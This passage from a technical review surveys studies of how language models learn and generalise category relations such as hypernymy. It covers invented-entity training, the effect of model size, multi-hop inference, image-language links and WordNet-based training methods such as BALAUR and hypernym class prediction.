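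The learned grouping also affected how the models handled new information in a prompt. For this test, two 1-billion-parameter models were trained only on the shared properties, and the private ones first appeared in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended one entity's private property to its partner. When the properties in the prompt implied a different grouping, the models came to follow the prompt rather than their training.

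### Does a larger model generalise less?

Models trained on more ordinary text before the invented facts mostly generalised better. Larger models did worse. With the same invented text, the induction advantage was smaller in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia than in the 70-million-parameter one, and smaller in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 than in the 1-billion-parameter one.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models can store each fact quickly and so gain little from grouping the entities, while it is easier for a small model to learn what the members of a pair have in common. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and already had a smaller advantage in the first 1,000 steps. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a related trade-off. As the training text grows, a model stores more about individual passages until it reaches its capacity,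 then replaces some of this with more general knowledge. But 55 facts come nowhere near filling even the smallest Pythia, so the limit here would have to be how fast the model learns rather than how much it can store.

A large model that declines to extend the property to *ruper* may be drawing the better conclusion. Every one of the 5,000 batches states that *bisder* chubbles bragely, and none states this of *ruper*, although *ruper* appears in every batch too. A careful reader would eventually conclude that *ruper* does not do it. People in the experiments with robins and sesamoid bones hear the fact only once, so they have no such evidence. The results do not establish whether this explains the models' behavior. The models also differ in more than size, because each kept the learning rate of its original training, which sets how far the parameters move at each step.

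Evidence from rarer material suggests the opposite. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters from scratch and inserted two artificial tasks into the training text. One task was to compare two tokens by their place in a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. An ordering is asymmetrical and transitive, as hypernymy is, so a model that grasps it can judge pairs that were not in its training text. The researchers put half of the 10,000 possible examples into the training text and kept the rest for testing. The frequency of the examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one in every ten batches.

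Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they also did well on pairs they had not seen. Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference. Each rare example adjusts a small model slightly, but updates from ordinary text undo the adjustment before the next example arrives. A larger model keeps enough of each adjustment for later examples to build on. On this account, memorising helps a model generalise because it must retain examples long enough to learn what they have in common.

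The two studies may both be right, because they present training data to their models so differently. Sobotka and colleagues repeat each fact in every batch, so even a small model has no time to forget it. When they tried sparser schedules, the models failed to learn the facts. Most real words are closer to the sparse case, and developers usually increase the amount of text along with the size of the model. The finding that larger models do worse therefore applies to a fixed, heavily repeated set of facts, and it gives no reason to expect a large commercial model to be worse at categories than a small one.

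### Categories that have no names

The invented text never names a pair or a group, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to the word *bird*. Sobotka and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because a label such as "is an animal" is formally one more property that all the members share. If so, a model that reads the label for some members should extend it to the others. Studies of real words could not cleanly run this test of unseen pairs. Sobotka and colleagues did not run it, though adding labels to their text would be simple.

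The argument also leaves out part of hypernymy. *Bird* is a noun that appears in its own sentences and has its own properties, whereas two partners in the tree are only similar to each other. A model could extend a property from *bisder* to *ruper* because their contexts are similar, without representing any group that contains both. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Sloman's 1993 account of human induction relies on shared features and needs no categories.

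Experiments with named categories are less encouraging. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced its words with nonsense, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". They wrote 2,200 short articles based on this hierarchy and fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on them. They then tested the model with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were true of other categories in the hierarchy.

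After this training, the model did better than chance on reversed statements, such as "abmes include gruds" when it had read only that gruds are a type of abmes. The researchers suspect that other facts in the articles helped. For example, if the text also mentions that eagles have wings, a model can use that fact to connect eagles with birds. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the name of the parent category. From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are warm-blooded", the model had to work out that gruds are warm-blooded. It did poorly on these questions. Putting the articles in the prompt hardly improved its answers, though it had helped a good deal with the other questions.

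Similar results come from tests that require a model to combine two facts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained on at least 100 new facts could recall 98% to 100% of them but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the questions that linked them. This held for Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters.

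In the world of *bisder* and *ruper*, a model can succeed because two names appear in the same contexts. Inheriting a property through a category name takes two steps, from the member to the category name and from that name to the property. Models do this much less reliably when they learn both facts in further training. They may fail because they have difficulty retrieving stored facts in sequence. Scores rose when Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out the implications of the articles and added these to the training text.

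### Withholding the category names from pictures

Xu and colleagues used real category names, but they controlled only the training of the link between their image network, DINOv2, and their language models, which come from the Qwen3 family. The language models' own training text surely included the fact that crows are birds. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so it could not supply the category names.

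They first checked whether the language models could answer in text. For 16,903 questions like "Is it true that a parrot is a type of bird?", they averaged the F-scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 78.5 and the 1.7-billion-parameter one scored 88.5. Always answering "no" would score 46.7, because most of the correct answers are "no".

The link then learned from photographs of 1,216 kinds of object, with questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?". In the full version of the training, some questions used one of 53 hypernyms, such as *animal*. When the researchers removed these questions, systems with a trained language model still beat the baseline on hypernyms in new photographs, while systems whose language model had random parameters stayed close to chance.

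The researchers then scrambled the labels to see whether the language model was applying a rule of the form "if it is a crow, it is a bird". Such a rule should work whatever the pictures show. They repeated the test with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, without any hypernyms in the link's training:

| Labels in the link's training | Score for hypernyms in new pictures |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
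| Scrambled within a category (pictures of penguins labelled "crow") | 79.8 |
| Scrambled across categories (pictures of kayaks labelled "crow") | 50.0 |
| None: always the more common answer | 39.2 |

Scrambling across categories reduced performance to chance, which is nearly 50 on these questions. How well a system recognised a hypernym depended on how similar that hypernym's pictures were, and was unrelated to how well the language model had answered text questions about it.

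This counts against a simple rule, but the training may also have allowed the link to avoid the rule. The link was trained only on yes-or-no answers, so any signal that made the language model answer yes to "crow" would have worked, whether or not it carried the rest of what the model associates with crows. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped whole categories, so that the names of birds went with pictures of school supplies. Each category still looked consistent, and the score fell only from 57.5 to 51.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model can apparently accept the wrong pictures for birds if they resemble each other.

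### Teaching hypernymy during training

Other researchers have tried to teach models hypernymy directly, using data from WordNet. If BERT failed because it had seen too few examples of the relation, this training should have fixed the problem.

Mircea and Cheung (2023), in *BALAUR*, trained a model of the same design as the larger BERT, adding a small network for each of four relations: hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy. The hypernymy network takes the model's vector for a word such as *fox* and pulls it towards vectors for *canine* and *animal*, while pushing it away from unrelated concepts. If S(i, j) is the similarity between word i and a correct concept j, the training reduces:

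loss = −ln( e^S(i, j) ÷ Σₖ e^S(i, k) )

The sum runs over all 15,612 concepts. The researchers compared the result with a model that had the same training without the added networks. They tested both on 5,217 prompts of the form "In the context of hypernymy, a dog is a type of ___", and on inferences such as the step from "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" to "… in a car":

| Test | Without BALAUR (%) | With BALAUR (%) |
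|---|---|---|
| Correct hypernym first, any word allowed | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Correct hypernym first, listed hypernyms only | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Prompts answered by repeating the noun | 87.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi-to-car inferences, after general training in inference | 65.5 | 76.9 |

The prompt scores are very low partly because the marking gives full credit only if every listed hypernym ranks above every wrong word, and the list contains only immediate hypernyms. Even so, direct teaching barely helped the model name categories. It did make the model less likely to repeat the word in the prompt. For *church*, the ordinary model gave "church" a probability of 75%, while the BALAUR model gave it 27% and raised "building" to 21%.

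Inference improved more, including on new words. In a version of the test with further training on such inferences, accuracy rose from 58% to 72% on pairs where the added networks had covered neither word. The model may have learned something about the relation itself, or its vectors may have become better in general, since it also improved at filling ordinary gaps. The training data from WordNet was also flawed. Because the method used every sense of a word, it taught the model that a cat is a kind of whip, a sense that refers to the cat-o'-nine-tails.

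Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction*, used hypernyms to train autoregressive models. Early in training, the model often has to predict only a word's class, such as "metallic element" for both *iron* and *magnesium*, and later it has to predict the exact word. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, the method sorted about 71,600 of the less common words into 3,383 classes. The aim was to help the model learn rare words from common words in the same class that appear in similar sentences.

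The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity fell by 0.6% to 1.9% on the Wikipedia articles and by 1.3% to 3.1% on summaries of scientific papers. For the words that had been through the class stage, it fell from 349 to about 340 in the smallest model, so they were still very hard to predict.

Bai and colleagues compared the two models occurrence by occurrence and found that the model trained on classes had a larger lead on rarer words. Ordinary tuning, by contrast, improved predictions for all but the rarest words. Attentive mimicking, which gives a rare word a new vector after training, also helped BERT with rare words, but hardly with their hypernyms. It is unknown whether class prediction would help with the hypernyms of rare words, because Bai and colleagues measured only how well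 their models predicted text.

The results depended heavily on when the model was taught the classes. Predicting the class and the word together throughout training raised perplexity on the Wikipedia articles from 34.5 to between 36 and 46, depending on the set-up. Including the most common words in the classes also worsened perplexity, to 40.1.
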